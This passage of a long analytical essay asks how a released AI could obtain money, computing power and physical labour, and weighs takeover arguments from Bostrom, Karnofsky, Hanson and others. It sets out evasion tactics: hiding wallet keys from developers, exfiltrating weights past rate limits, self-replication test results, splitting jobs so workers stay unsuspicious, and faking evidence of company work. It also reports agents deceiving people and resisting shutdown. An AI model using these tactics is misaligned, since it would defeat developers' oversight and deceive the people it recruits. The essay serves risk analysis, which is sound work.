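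An AI can control money without legal standing. Drug dealers can't enforce their contracts in court either, yet some of them become very rich. But an AI without legal standing has no legal remedy if someone cheats it, and the authorities can seize its money without having to consider whether it has any rights.

### Human partners, companies and cryptocurrency

A human partner weakens nearly all of these barriers. The partner passes the identity check with a real passport, answers the bank's questions and signs contracts. He doesn't have to know he is working for an AI. Criminals already use online job advertisements to recruit people to receive and forward stolen money, and many of the recruits believe they are working for a real business.

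The partner then legally owns the money and can take it for himself. The AI can't sue him, and it can't report him without drawing attention to itself. It would have to keep him loyal with regular payments or threats, or divide the money among enough partners that no one partner could ruin it. But each additional partner might tell someone about the arrangement.

A company can own property, sign contracts and sue, and it continues to exist if a particular employee leaves. People have to set it up, though, and a bank will normally ask who owns and controls it. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may let an AI control a company with no human owner. A person could form a limited liability company, write its operating agreement so that the company must do whatever the AI decides, and then resign as its only member. Other lawyers doubt that this would work, and many state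 laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. In practice, an AI could get much the same result from a company whose human owner follows its instructions.

Cryptocurrency can be held without a bank. Anyone can create a wallet without showing identification, and whoever has its secret key can spend what it contains. An AI can store a key as easily as a person can. With a currency such as bitcoin, no company can freeze the wallet or reverse a payment. Some sellers of computing and online services accept cryptocurrency directly. Since 2025, the company Coinbase has also promoted a standard called x402, which lets software pay for online services without first opening an account with the seller.

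An AI that alone held the key to a cryptocurrency wallet would have full control of the money in it, which it could hardly have through a bank. But if the AI runs on its developer's servers and writes the key in its notes, the developer can read the key and empty the wallet. To rely on the money, the AI would have to run on its own hardware or hide the key somewhere its developer can't read.

Most cryptocurrency transactions are permanently public, so investigators can follow stolen coins from one wallet to the next. The large exchanges that convert coins into ordinary money check identities and can freeze accounts. The companies behind the most popular stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar, can freeze accounts too. Nobody can reverse a bitcoin payment, so an AI that falls for a scam can't get its money back.

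These limits do more to restrict how much an AI could spend than to prevent it from holding any money. A person can rent a server for a month with a few hundred dollars in cryptocurrency and little risk of being asked questions. Moving a hundred million dollars without attracting investigators is much harder, though human hackers have done it.

### Whether AIs should be allowed to own property

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues that barring AIs from owning property makes them more dangerous, because an AI that can't lawfully own anything has less to lose by breaking the law. The paper considers future AIs that can pursue long-term plans and have goals people don't share. People will want to switch off or retrain such an AI, and the AI will want to prevent this, since either would stop it from achieving its goals. Each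 side then has a reason to attack first.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. The payoffs below are made up for illustration, with the AI's first in each pair.

| | People leave the AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves people alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
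| AI attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If they attack, it gets 1 by fighting back and 0 by doing nothing. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to people, so each side ends up with 1 when each could have had 3.

Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A legal right not to be switched off doesn't help much either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it and it would benefit the AI only at their expense. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which companies already have. An AI could agree to work on a cure for a disease in return for computing power to use as it liked. Both sides would gain from each deal and could expect many more as long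 as neither destroyed the other.

Suppose future trade is worth 4 extra points to each side, but only if both keep the peace. Peace then gives each side 7 points, more than the 5 from a surprise attack, so neither has a reason to strike first. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so each side also has to believe that the other will keep the peace.

The proposal depends on people having something to sell. If AIs eventually do everything better and more cheaply, trade with people might be worth only 1 point to them. Peace would then give an AI 4 points, so attacking would again be the better choice. Salib and Goldstein reply that people will have something valuable to offer for much longer than many expect, partly because they may stay better than AIs at certain tasks.

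Guive Assadi of the AI company Mechanize defends property rights for AIs in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. He thinks that even if people did no useful work and lived off land and shares, AIs would leave their property alone, because taking it would make all property less secure, including the AIs' own. He compares this to Alaska, where property is worth something like a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the constitution and divide it among themselves, but then every state would worry about being next. He adds that if AIs could demand wages, companies would have a stronger commercial reason to build AIs whose goals match people's.

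Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objects that AIs could treat those who produce something differently from those who don't. Property rights are useful because they help productive people coordinate and give them a reason to invest. In the future Assadi describes, people would do neither, so AIs could take everything people owned and still respect one another's property. Assadi answers that newer AIs will make today's AIs obsolete, and an AI that expects this wouldn't want to set a precedent for robbing the unproductive. Filan points out that it might be possible to upgrade AIs in ways that don't work on people, which would give AIs less reason to fear obsolescence.

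Filan's objection is the most serious one, because history contains many property systems that protected insiders and robbed everyone else. British settlers in Tasmania, a case he and Assadi also discuss, took the island from the people who lived there while respecting each other's land titles. The settlers didn't need to fear that they would be next, since everyone could see who belonged to which group, and the difference between an AI and a human would be at least as easy to see.

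Property rights would give an AI the strongest reason to behave well while it still needed people. Once it no longer did, that reason would weaken, but the AI would keep what it had earned. By then it might lawfully own data centres and employ thousands of people, and a bank would have no grounds to freeze its accounts. A government that had granted the rights could still withdraw them, but trying to would bring back the conflict that Salib and Goldstein want to avoid.

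An AI with a human partner or a cryptocurrency wallet can get around a ban on ownership. Regulators could tax and inspect a registered account, and a court could seize its contents after a crime. Both would have much less power over money hidden under other people's names. This is an argument for letting AIs hold limited sums in accounts that people can see, which is a far smaller step than giving them the same property rights as a company. Even Assadi would withhold property rights from current AIs and give them only to AIs whose goals stay consistent from one situation to the next. He didn't think Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when he recorded the episode, met that standard.

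## How a released AI could get computers and physical work

An AI with money would still need a computer to run on and people or machines for physical work. An agent that breaks into other systems still depends on its developer's servers, however many outside accounts it controls.

OpenAI's agents apparently took an interest in this problem. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a follow-up published a year after the book of that name, reports that groups of agents systematically investigated their own mortality over the summer. The groups still ended one after another, and new ones started.

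To survive a shutdown, an AI needs a copy of itself somewhere else. The copy needs the weights, hardware with enough memory to hold them, electricity, and an owner who doesn't turn the machine off. Renting a server provides everything except the weights, as long as someone pays the rent and the owner has no reason to investigate the customer. But the weights are hard to buy if the model's developer keeps them secret.

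An agent could also leave a different model behind. Many capable models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. An agent could install one on an outside server with instructions to carry on its work, and it would keep running after the developer shut down the original. This successor would probably be less capable. An AI might accept such a replacement if it mainly wanted to get something done, but not if it wanted to preserve itself.

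### What it costs to run a copy

The cost of running a model depends mostly on how much memory it needs. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, is about this size. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models.

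The H100, an AI chip that many cloud companies rent out, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A standard server holds eight, for a total of 640 gigabytes, so the model needs two servers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 per chip per hour for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. Sixteen chips cost $1,052 a day at the lower price, or about $384,000 a year, and about $495,000 a year at the advertised price.

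Engineers often compress a model by storing each parameter in half a byte, which loses some accuracy. The trillion-parameter model then fits on one server, which halves the cost. Smaller models are far cheaper to run. *GPU rental prices*, from overfeed.news, shows single cards with 96 gigabytes of memory renting for about $1.40 an hour in November.

| Parameters | Storage | Memory for the weights | Hardware | Cost per day | Cost per year |
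|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 byte each | 1,000 GB | 16 H100s | $1,052 | $384,000 |
| 1 trillion | Half a byte each | 500 GB | 8 H100s | $526 | $192,000 |
| 122 billion | 1 byte each | 122 GB | Two 96 GB cards | $67 | $24,500 |
| 27 billion | 1 byte each | 27 GB | One 96 GB card | $34 | $12,300 |

The $50,000 that Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal would pay to run the trillion-parameter model on two servers for about seven weeks, or the 27-billion-parameter model for about four years. Each copy of the weights can serve many agents at once, because a server handles many conversations in parallel. But a couple of servers could support far fewer agents than the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched in July.

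Renting computers may be getting easier. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of AI computing in late 2026. A cloud company with idle servers has less reason to be selective about its customers.

An AI could instead hijack computers, but few of the world's computers can run a large model. To run a trillion-parameter model on home computers, an AI would have to divide it among dozens of them. The machines would have to exchange data for every word the model wrote, and home internet connections are too slow to do that at a useful speed. But a 27-billion-parameter model takes up only about 14 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, so it fits on a good gaming computer. The botnets in Anthropic's October warning could therefore run small models today, but probably not models close to Anthropic's best.

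Some people doubt that an AI could survive on the internet because it would have only the computing power it could rent or steal, while the people hunting it could use AIs running in entire data centres. They also argue that a large model uses so much computing power that somebody is likely to notice the bill. This is a good argument about large models at today's prices, but it gets weaker as small models improve.

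### Copying a model to another machine

Small models can already copy themselves in tests. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had models attack machines that each had one of four kinds of security flaw. An agent had to find and exploit the flaw in a web application, extract credentials, and start a working copy of a model on the machine, with the same software and instructions as the agent. The copy could then attack the next machine.

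Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model running on a single chip, succeeded in 33% of attempts, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, at 81%. Earlier, Claude Opus 4 had succeeded in 6% of attempts and GPT-5 in none. The OpenAI and Anthropic models copied Qwen's weights because their own stay on their developers' servers.

The number of copies grows only if each copy produces more than one new copy on average before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 33%, a copy needs to find at least four suitable targets, and at 81% it needs two. A suitable target must have a flaw the model can exploit and a chip that can run the model, and most servers that host websites have no such chip. The experiment measured how well models can break in and copy themselves, not how many suitable machines the internet contains.

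Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032*, argues that models trying to replicate themselves now get stuck more on identity checks and staying in place than on raw ability. This is one commentator's view, but it fits these results, which don't show that a copy could keep running for months. Hetzscholdt also notes that nobody can take back open weights once they are released.

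A model with secret weights would first have to get them out of its developer's systems. Sending 1,000 gigabytes takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. An agent with administrator access might be able to remove such a limit, and OpenAI's agents gained such access to one of the company's research clusters in July.

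As of February, the evidence for this kind of escape came from laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which researchers told a model that certain weights were its own, and it copied them to new servers. The report judged that a large gap remained between demonstrations like this and robust persistence. It also found that agents couldn't yet work independently long enough to cause a loss of control, because they lost track of longer tasks and often failed to adapt to obstacles. That second finding now looks dated, since OpenAI's agents kept up a coordinated attack for days in July.

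### Running unnoticed inside an AI company

A rogue AI might do best to stay on its developer's own servers, where it already has hardware and doesn't have to move its weights. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

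According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents couldn't have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn from the first assessment without the public knowing, and one might have done so if it had had worse results to report.

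The attack on Hugging Face is consistent with METR's conclusion, but it also shows that the conclusion depends heavily on someone investigating. The agents didn't survive the shutdown on July 12, but OpenAI wasn't actively investigating and took another week to learn what they had done.

In October, METR's David Rein still thought AIs were relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026), he notes that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the agents' written reasoning. He links to an OpenAI case in which a monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Rein warns that monitoring only works if the agent can't tamper with it, and he wants companies to protect the systems that record and display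 what agents do.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second such report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". So newer models have made a rogue deployment more plausible, but none of these sources reports one that survived a determined effort to shut it down.

### Ordering goods by email

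Any hardware an AI uses needs people to supply power, replace parts and repair buildings. To do without those people, an AI would need some way to act on the physical world.

In a 2008 essay on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky described one way an AI with only an internet connection could get physical work done. The AI works out how to design useful proteins, then emails orders to companies that make biological material for laboratories. It finds a person it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving the parcels and combining their contents. This produces very simple molecular machinery, which the AI uses to build better machinery until it no longer needs help.

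In this story, the AI doesn't need its own laboratory, and the person who helps it doesn't have to understand the plan. Yudkowsky used the story to illustrate how intelligence could turn into physical power, and a smarter AI might well find a different way to do this.

The later version in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is less specific, and suggests that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory. Such assistants would be harder to find than someone who can accept a parcel, and harder to fool, because they would know more about what they were handling. But they could also notice and correct mistakes.

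AI has already made progress on the first step of the 2008 scenario. By 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could accurately predict the structures of many proteins, and researchers now use AI to design new proteins. But designing machinery that can build more machinery is much harder than predicting or designing a single protein, and it remains hypothetical.

Suppliers are another obstacle. Many companies that make DNA to order check both the order and the customer, although in many countries this is voluntary and some companies are less careful than others. Checking an order against known dangers might miss something entirely new, but a supplier can still refuse a customer who has no connection to a recognised laboratory. The customer check is harder to get around with a clever design, so the AI would need a helper with the right job or a convincing false identity.

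Buying ordinary goods involves far fewer checks. Anyone with a payment card can order computer parts or tools online, and sellers rarely ask what they are for.

### Hiring people

In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. During the test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

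OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included this episode, which became a standard example of an AI using a person. A human tester operated the website for GPT-4, so it had more help than the story suggests. The testers also found it ineffective at gathering resources or copying itself without help.

AI agents can hire people directly for physical tasks through RentAHuman, a marketplace that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched in February 2026. It started slowly. *Rent-a-Human* (Landes, 2026) reports that the site claimed more than 70,000 registered workers when researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A job collecting a parcel for $40 had drawn 30 applicants, but nobody had completed it. A reporter spent two days looking for work on the site and earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

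Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an AI agent that was helping run a convention, noticed the beer was running low, and paid a person to deliver more.

By October, people were still posting most of the jobs. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) cites an analysis by MIT researcher Iman YeckehZaare of 779 listings, of which 676 were labeled as posted by humans, 72 by agents and 31 by "other". These labels can't be checked from the public data. Only about half the jobs needed a human body. In one that did, an artist paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them.

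Another listing, in Porto, offered €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. The listing didn't include a reason, and somebody did it. This suggests that a person doing a small, legal errand may not ask what it is for, although the task was harmless, so it isn't evidence that people would do something dangerous for a stranger. An AI could divide a larger job into small errands like this one, so that no worker saw enough to become suspicious.

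Workers seem plentiful. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles and lists over 100 countries. Many of these profiles may be inactive, but even the neglected parcel job had 30 applicants. It is harder to get someone to finish the job and to confirm remotely that they did it properly.

RentAHuman is also trying out longer jobs. According to its profile at the startup investor Y Combinator, the company is using an AI-managed laundromat to learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from operational failures. The profile lists a team of three, so the company probably can't examine every listing closely. But it holds payments in escrow until the work is done, which gives it a chance to block a suspicious job. An AI could also avoid services built for agents and pretend to be a person on any ordinary freelancing site, where a worker would have little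 reason to doubt it.

Groups of people will sometimes turn up for an AI without pay. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. It also mentions hundreds of people who gathered for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. But humans ran the website that advertised the parade, so that example is better evidence that crowds believe what they read online than that an AI can organise them.

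### Robots and remote laboratories

Robots would let an AI avoid relying on workers who might refuse. The same supplement argues that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, and that a sufficiently smart AI could take control of them by hacking or by manipulating people. If so, a capable AI could do much more with existing robots than their owners can, because it would supply better software.

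Not everyone agrees that software is the main problem. In October, EconoTimes cited the robotics investor Amulya Vishwanath as saying that robotic hands and actuators (the parts that make a robot move) are still being developed, as are software and safety standards. Better control by an AI would not overcome the physical limits of a robot's hands.

Factories had more than four million industrial robots by 2023, but most are fixed in place and equipped for one kind of job. An AI that took over a welding robot in a car factory could weld cars or damage them until somebody cut the power. Robots that can move around are easier to put to new uses, but most of them are still small or specialised. In 2024 hackers took over robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities and used them to shout insults at their owners, but they could not have done much more with a vacuum cleaner.

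The supplement also suggests that AI companies might put their AIs in charge of fleets of robots, and that more robots will be available the longer AIs take to become very capable. An AI could then get robots without hacking anything, just as commercial agents now get accounts. But people would still have to repair the robots until other robots could do it.

Remote laboratories come closer to what the 2008 scenario needs. A customer sends instructions over the internet, and automated equipment measures, mixes and heats the samples. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to such equipment in 2023. Their system, Coscientist, planned and ran several well-known chemical reactions, although people had to carry the sample plates between machines.

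Commercial remote laboratories also need staff to unpack deliveries, load materials and clear equipment jams. These people may not study every experiment, but the laboratory keeps records of who its customers are and what they ran. A remote laboratory is therefore worse than a rented server for an AI that wants to work in secret, because the server's owner usually can't see what a customer is doing.

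### Delays, errors and repeated cooperation

A physical plan has many steps, and an AI has little control over how long each one takes, however fast it thinks. If 20 steps have to happen one after another and each involves a three-day delivery, the plan takes two months. The AI could save time by placing several orders at once, but then more people would be handling them.

Errors also add up. If each of the 20 steps has a 95% chance of working, the chance that they all work the first time is only 36%. But if the AI can retry each failed step once, the overall chance rises to about 95%. Ordinary mistakes would therefore slow an AI down more than stop it, as long as nobody became suspicious.

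Suspicion is harder to recover from, and the risk of it grows with the number of steps in the plan. If each step carried a 2% chance that somebody involved would report the AI, the chance of at least one report would be about 33% over 20 steps and 87% over 100. These numbers are made up, and one report won't always lead to an investigation.

Yudkowsky's scenario is short because the AI gets nearly everything right by thinking. A sceptic would reply that even very clever inventors need a lot of trial and error to develop new technology, because some facts about materials and living cells can only be learned through experiments. Each round of experiments would require more orders, deliveries and work from the helpers. On this view, the plan would be more like running a research company for several years than arranging a single mysterious delivery.

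The sceptic is clearly right about current models, since agents still have trouble getting a parcel collected. Better predictions would let a far more intelligent AI skip some experiments, as AlphaFold has already let human biologists do, but nobody knows how many it would still need.

An AI with a long plan would also need people to keep cooperating. Persuading somebody to do one odd favour is fairly easy, but a laboratory or a data centre needs staff who come back every day. Those staff learn more about their employer over time, and they can quit, ask for more money or talk to a journalist.

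Most of them may never have a reason to. Plenty of people work for companies whose owners they have never met, and Luna's staff work in a shop openly run by an AI, although Andon Labs backs it. An AI running a business that looked ordinary would have to pay its employees on time and give them work that made sense by itself, but it wouldn't have to win them over to its real aims.

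## Whether resources follow from release

An AI would need several steps to acquire money, rented servers and a willing staff, and it could fail at any step. Much of the separation view's appeal is that an AI with a fair chance at each step may still have a poor chance of completing them all. Its overall chance is better if success at one step makes success at the others more likely.

### Five steps at even odds

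Suppose an AI has to get out, use other people's accounts, get money, run on computers that the developer can't switch off, and get people or machines to do physical work. If each step has a 50% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Now suppose the uncertainty is about the AI itself. It is equally likely to be very capable, with a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, or weak, with a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, the average of 90% and 10%. But the chance that all five succeed is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30%. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that the AI is very capable.

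So two people can agree on the probability of each step and still give probabilities for the outcome that differ by a factor of nine. They should also react differently to an early success. If the steps are unrelated, getting out leaves the AI's chance at the next step at 50%. If success at every step depends on the same ability, getting out raises the probability that the AI is the capable kind from 50% to 90%, and its chance at the next step rises to 82%.

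Ability might also help with most of the steps but not all of them.

| What the steps depend on | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|
| Each step is a separate 50% chance | 3% |
| One ability drives all five | 30% |
| One ability drives four, and the fifth is a 50% chance for any AI | 16% |
| One ability drives four, and the fifth is a 10% chance for any AI | 3% |

One obstacle that cleverness doesn't help overcome can therefore bring the risk back down to 3%. The numbers are invented, and a real AI could skip a step or find a way round it. But anyone who thinks an AI could complete one step and still be likely to fail another has to argue either that the steps need different abilities or that at least one of them hardly depends on ability.

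### Competing with the rest of the world

The economist Robin Hanson has argued with Yudkowsky for years about "foom", a scenario in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else. In *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the part of Hanson's book that describes this scenario, which Hanson thinks sounds like a comic book plot. An AI and its small team would start with a tiny share of the world's resources. Within days to months, they would have to become better than the rest of the world combined at stealing, innovating, or some mix of the two, while everyone else used their own AIs to innovate and guard against theft.

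This argument is good when applied to taking over the world, but weaker when applied to the steps before that. To rent a server, an AI only has to satisfy one company, and to steal money, it only has to beat one owner's security. The size of the world economy starts to matter when the AI's gains are large enough that many people would resist them.

Hanson also doubts that there is a single general ability for an AI to improve. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and believers in foom cite this as evidence for such an ability. Hanson replies that many separate parts of the brain contribute to each task, which would produce the same pattern. If he is right, an AI's designers can't make it better at everything by upgrading one part. But his explanation matters less to the chance of completing all five steps. If an AI that is good at one step tends to be good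 at the others, its chances of success at each step are linked, whatever the reason.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether AI abilities rise together in this way. It argues that general intelligence isn't a unified capacity, so an excellent IQ test result, for example, doesn't justify assuming that an AI has broad abilities. Current models fit this description. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the company's GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales when it tried to run real businesses. By the same argument, failing at an easy task doesn't show that an AI is weak in general, so an AI that is bad at running a business could still be excellent at stealing.

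In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that innovation mostly comes in many small improvements, with only an occasional big one. He gave the example of locomotives, whose best performance rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. If AI improves this way, one project is unlikely to get far ahead of the others, and problems should become visible before it is too late to deal with them.

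Hanson also thought then that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks like a bad forecast. He could still be right about small improvements, since many of them can add up quickly. But people have less time to react to visible problems than he expected.

### Power that depends on permission

Institutions might stop an AI even if no rival did. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson expects the most likely future to look like "lawful capitalism", with many organisations supplying many AIs. They would monitor and test their AIs closely, because testing is cheap and they have to pay for the damage their products do. He thinks the worst failures would resemble a manager stealing from a firm's owners or a military coup, which are bad but don't usually threaten the rest of the world.

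Hanson doesn't think kindness is the main reason people leave each other's property alone. Working adults could band together and take everything retired people own, but they would face punishment if they failed. If they succeeded, they would have shown others how to do the same to them. Hanson expects similar fears to restrain AIs. His argument resembles Assadi's about property rights, and Filan's objection applies here too, since AIs could agree to rob people without putting each other at risk.

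In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who worry about superintelligence fear that greater capability will lead to greater power, and so to a loss of control. They tend to assume that nobody can keep a very capable AI from gaining power, so they focus on making sure a powerful AI doesn't want to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI from gaining that power.

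Their methods mostly come from ordinary engineering and computer security. A company can give each system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Organisations also extend trust in stages. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them from the shop, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

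If this is right, at least one of the five steps depends on permission, and being cleverer helps an AI much less with that step than with the others. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that an AI also can't remove many of the limits on its power by improving its own design, because those limits are outside it.

But they also say these limits *should* be outside the AI, and call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. Requiring permission restrains an AI only if people are willing to refuse. The record so far is mixed, since many Claude Code users turn off permission checks.

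The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, also denies that intelligence readily turns into control. He points out that physicists don't run the world. Presidents and dictators are powerful because many people accept their authority and cooperate with them, and training an AI to excel at coding gives it none of that authority. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the usual commercial ways, rather than one AI to outthink everyone.

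### Bostrom's four phases

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a reason to expect one AI to manage every step. In its takeover scenario, researchers build an AI that increasingly helps to improve itself. The AI then takes over most of that work, and an intelligence explosion leaves it far more intelligent than any person. It hides its intentions while it prepares, so that its programmers don't shut it down, and acts openly only once it is capable enough not to need secrecy.

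According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to this part of the book, the AI escapes during the secret phase, and only if it needs to. By then it already has the abilities it will use outside. If it was initially poor at hacking or persuasion, it could have fixed that while improving itself. This link is stronger than the IQ pattern that Hanson disputes, because the AI would be deliberately removing its own weaknesses.

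Bostrom calls one of these abilities a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could outdo all of civilisation at hacking, persuasion and making money would have little trouble getting funds from a bank, so most of the argument is about whether such an AI could come to exist. Bostrom also limits his conclusion to cases where the AI has no intellectual peers and people haven't arranged effective safety measures in advance. Hanson expects there to be peers, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety measures.

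### Karnofsky's population of copies

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could overpower humanity without superpowers. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the company that trained this AI could use the same machines to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky estimates that it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. His estimate is based on a report by Ajeya Cotra and assumes that the AI arrives around 2036.

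We get such a figure by dividing the computing used in training by the computing one copy uses in a year. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ operations and a copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so each copy needs about 3 × 10²¹ operations a year, and the training machines can run roughly 300 million copies. If training took only 10²⁶ operations and each copy needed the same amount of computing, the machines could run about 30,000 copies. That is closer to the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched at once in July 2026 than to the population of a country.

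The copies could earn money, rent more hardware, and work out how to run more copies on the same machines. Karnofsky thinks they would also need at least one place that people couldn't easily shut down, which he calls an "AI headquarters". A fairly modest site would be enough to start with. The copies could get human allies to rent servers and buy property for them, so that on paper everything belonged to people. Or they could use their own company's servers and fake evidence that they were doing the company's work.

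Having many copies improves the odds at each step even if none of them is brilliant. If an AI makes ten independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. This only works if a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone and the attempts don't all fail for the same reason.

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it, because he wants to know whether they could. His calculation starts with copies that a company chooses to run on its own machines. He expects people to do most of the work of multiplying AIs, since it is profitable. His argument therefore applies much better to AIs that companies already use than to one that has just escaped and has to pay for its own servers.

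### How the arguments hold up against each other

Patel's comparison of people with nations supports Karnofsky's position more than Patel's. If intelligence mainly benefits large groups that cooperate well, then a large population of cooperating AIs should benefit from it most. A commenter on Patel's essay similarly argues that thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue a shared goal in ways people would find hard to prevent or even detect. Patel can still reply that the copies would lack authority, and that people would obey the firm's owners rather than its software. That would be an obstacle for AIs that gave orders openly, but AIs could also send instructions from a manager's email account, and employees usually follow such instructions without checking who wrote them.

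The LessWrong post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that a superintelligence could build its own highly productive economy from scratch, so the size of the existing one wouldn't matter. This seems too quick, because a new economy needs land, energy and materials, and people own nearly all of these. When a commenter asked whether the AI wouldn't still need a lot of resources, another suggested that it could get them by secretly renting out its services or manipulating its owners. Both are possible, but the dispute is about how difficult those steps would be. The mail-order scenario in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay at least describes a way to start with very little.

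The same post criticises Hanson's reliance on economic history. It argues that to find out what a 100-megaton bomb would do to New York, we'd study the physics of the explosion, not whether it fitted past growth trends. That works for bombs because physicists understand them well enough to do the calculation, but nobody has an equally good theory of how much an AI can achieve with a given amount of intelligence. One commenter replied that the post appealed to uncertainty without offering another basis for an estimate.

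Commenters under the post also debated whether owners would notice an AI's early growth. One objected that superintelligence can't explain why owners would miss it, because the AI isn't yet superintelligent at that stage. Others answered that owners overlook problems in much simpler software. Heartbleed, a flaw in the main encryption library used on the internet, went undiscovered for about two years, and Log4Shell for about seven. OpenAI's failure to notice its own agents' attack in July is better evidence, because those agents were not superintelligent and left plenty of traces. That failure also counts against Hanson's claim that companies closely monitor what they build.

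Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at persuading someone to act against their own interests. This matters because a very persuasive AI could persuade people to give it permission. AI has since beaten elite debaters and professional fundraisers, but the people it persuaded gave up very little. The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues is a closer test because participants missed out on money when Claude talked them into wrong answers. But its human persuaders weren't trained and the stakes were small, so the evidence weakens the prediction somewhat but doesn't clearly refute it.

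*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply their account of how people and AI will divide up work to "superintelligent" AI, because they consider the usual idea of it incoherent. They say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. That argument holds only if the AI helpers are trustworthy, and in Karnofsky's scenario the AIs that people turn to for help are working against them.

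For current models, the steps from release to resources are partly separate. But an AI doesn't need a different skill for each step. One that was good enough at hacking could steal money, hijack servers, and search stolen mailboxes for secrets to blackmail people with. That narrow ability could then get it from release to resources about as well as general intelligence would.

Obstacles that depend on permission are harder to get past by hacking alone. For example, an AI can't hack its way to a genuine passport, though a human partner can supply one. Whether such obstacles keep the overall risk low therefore depends on how easily AIs can find and keep human partners.

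### What a delay between steps is worth

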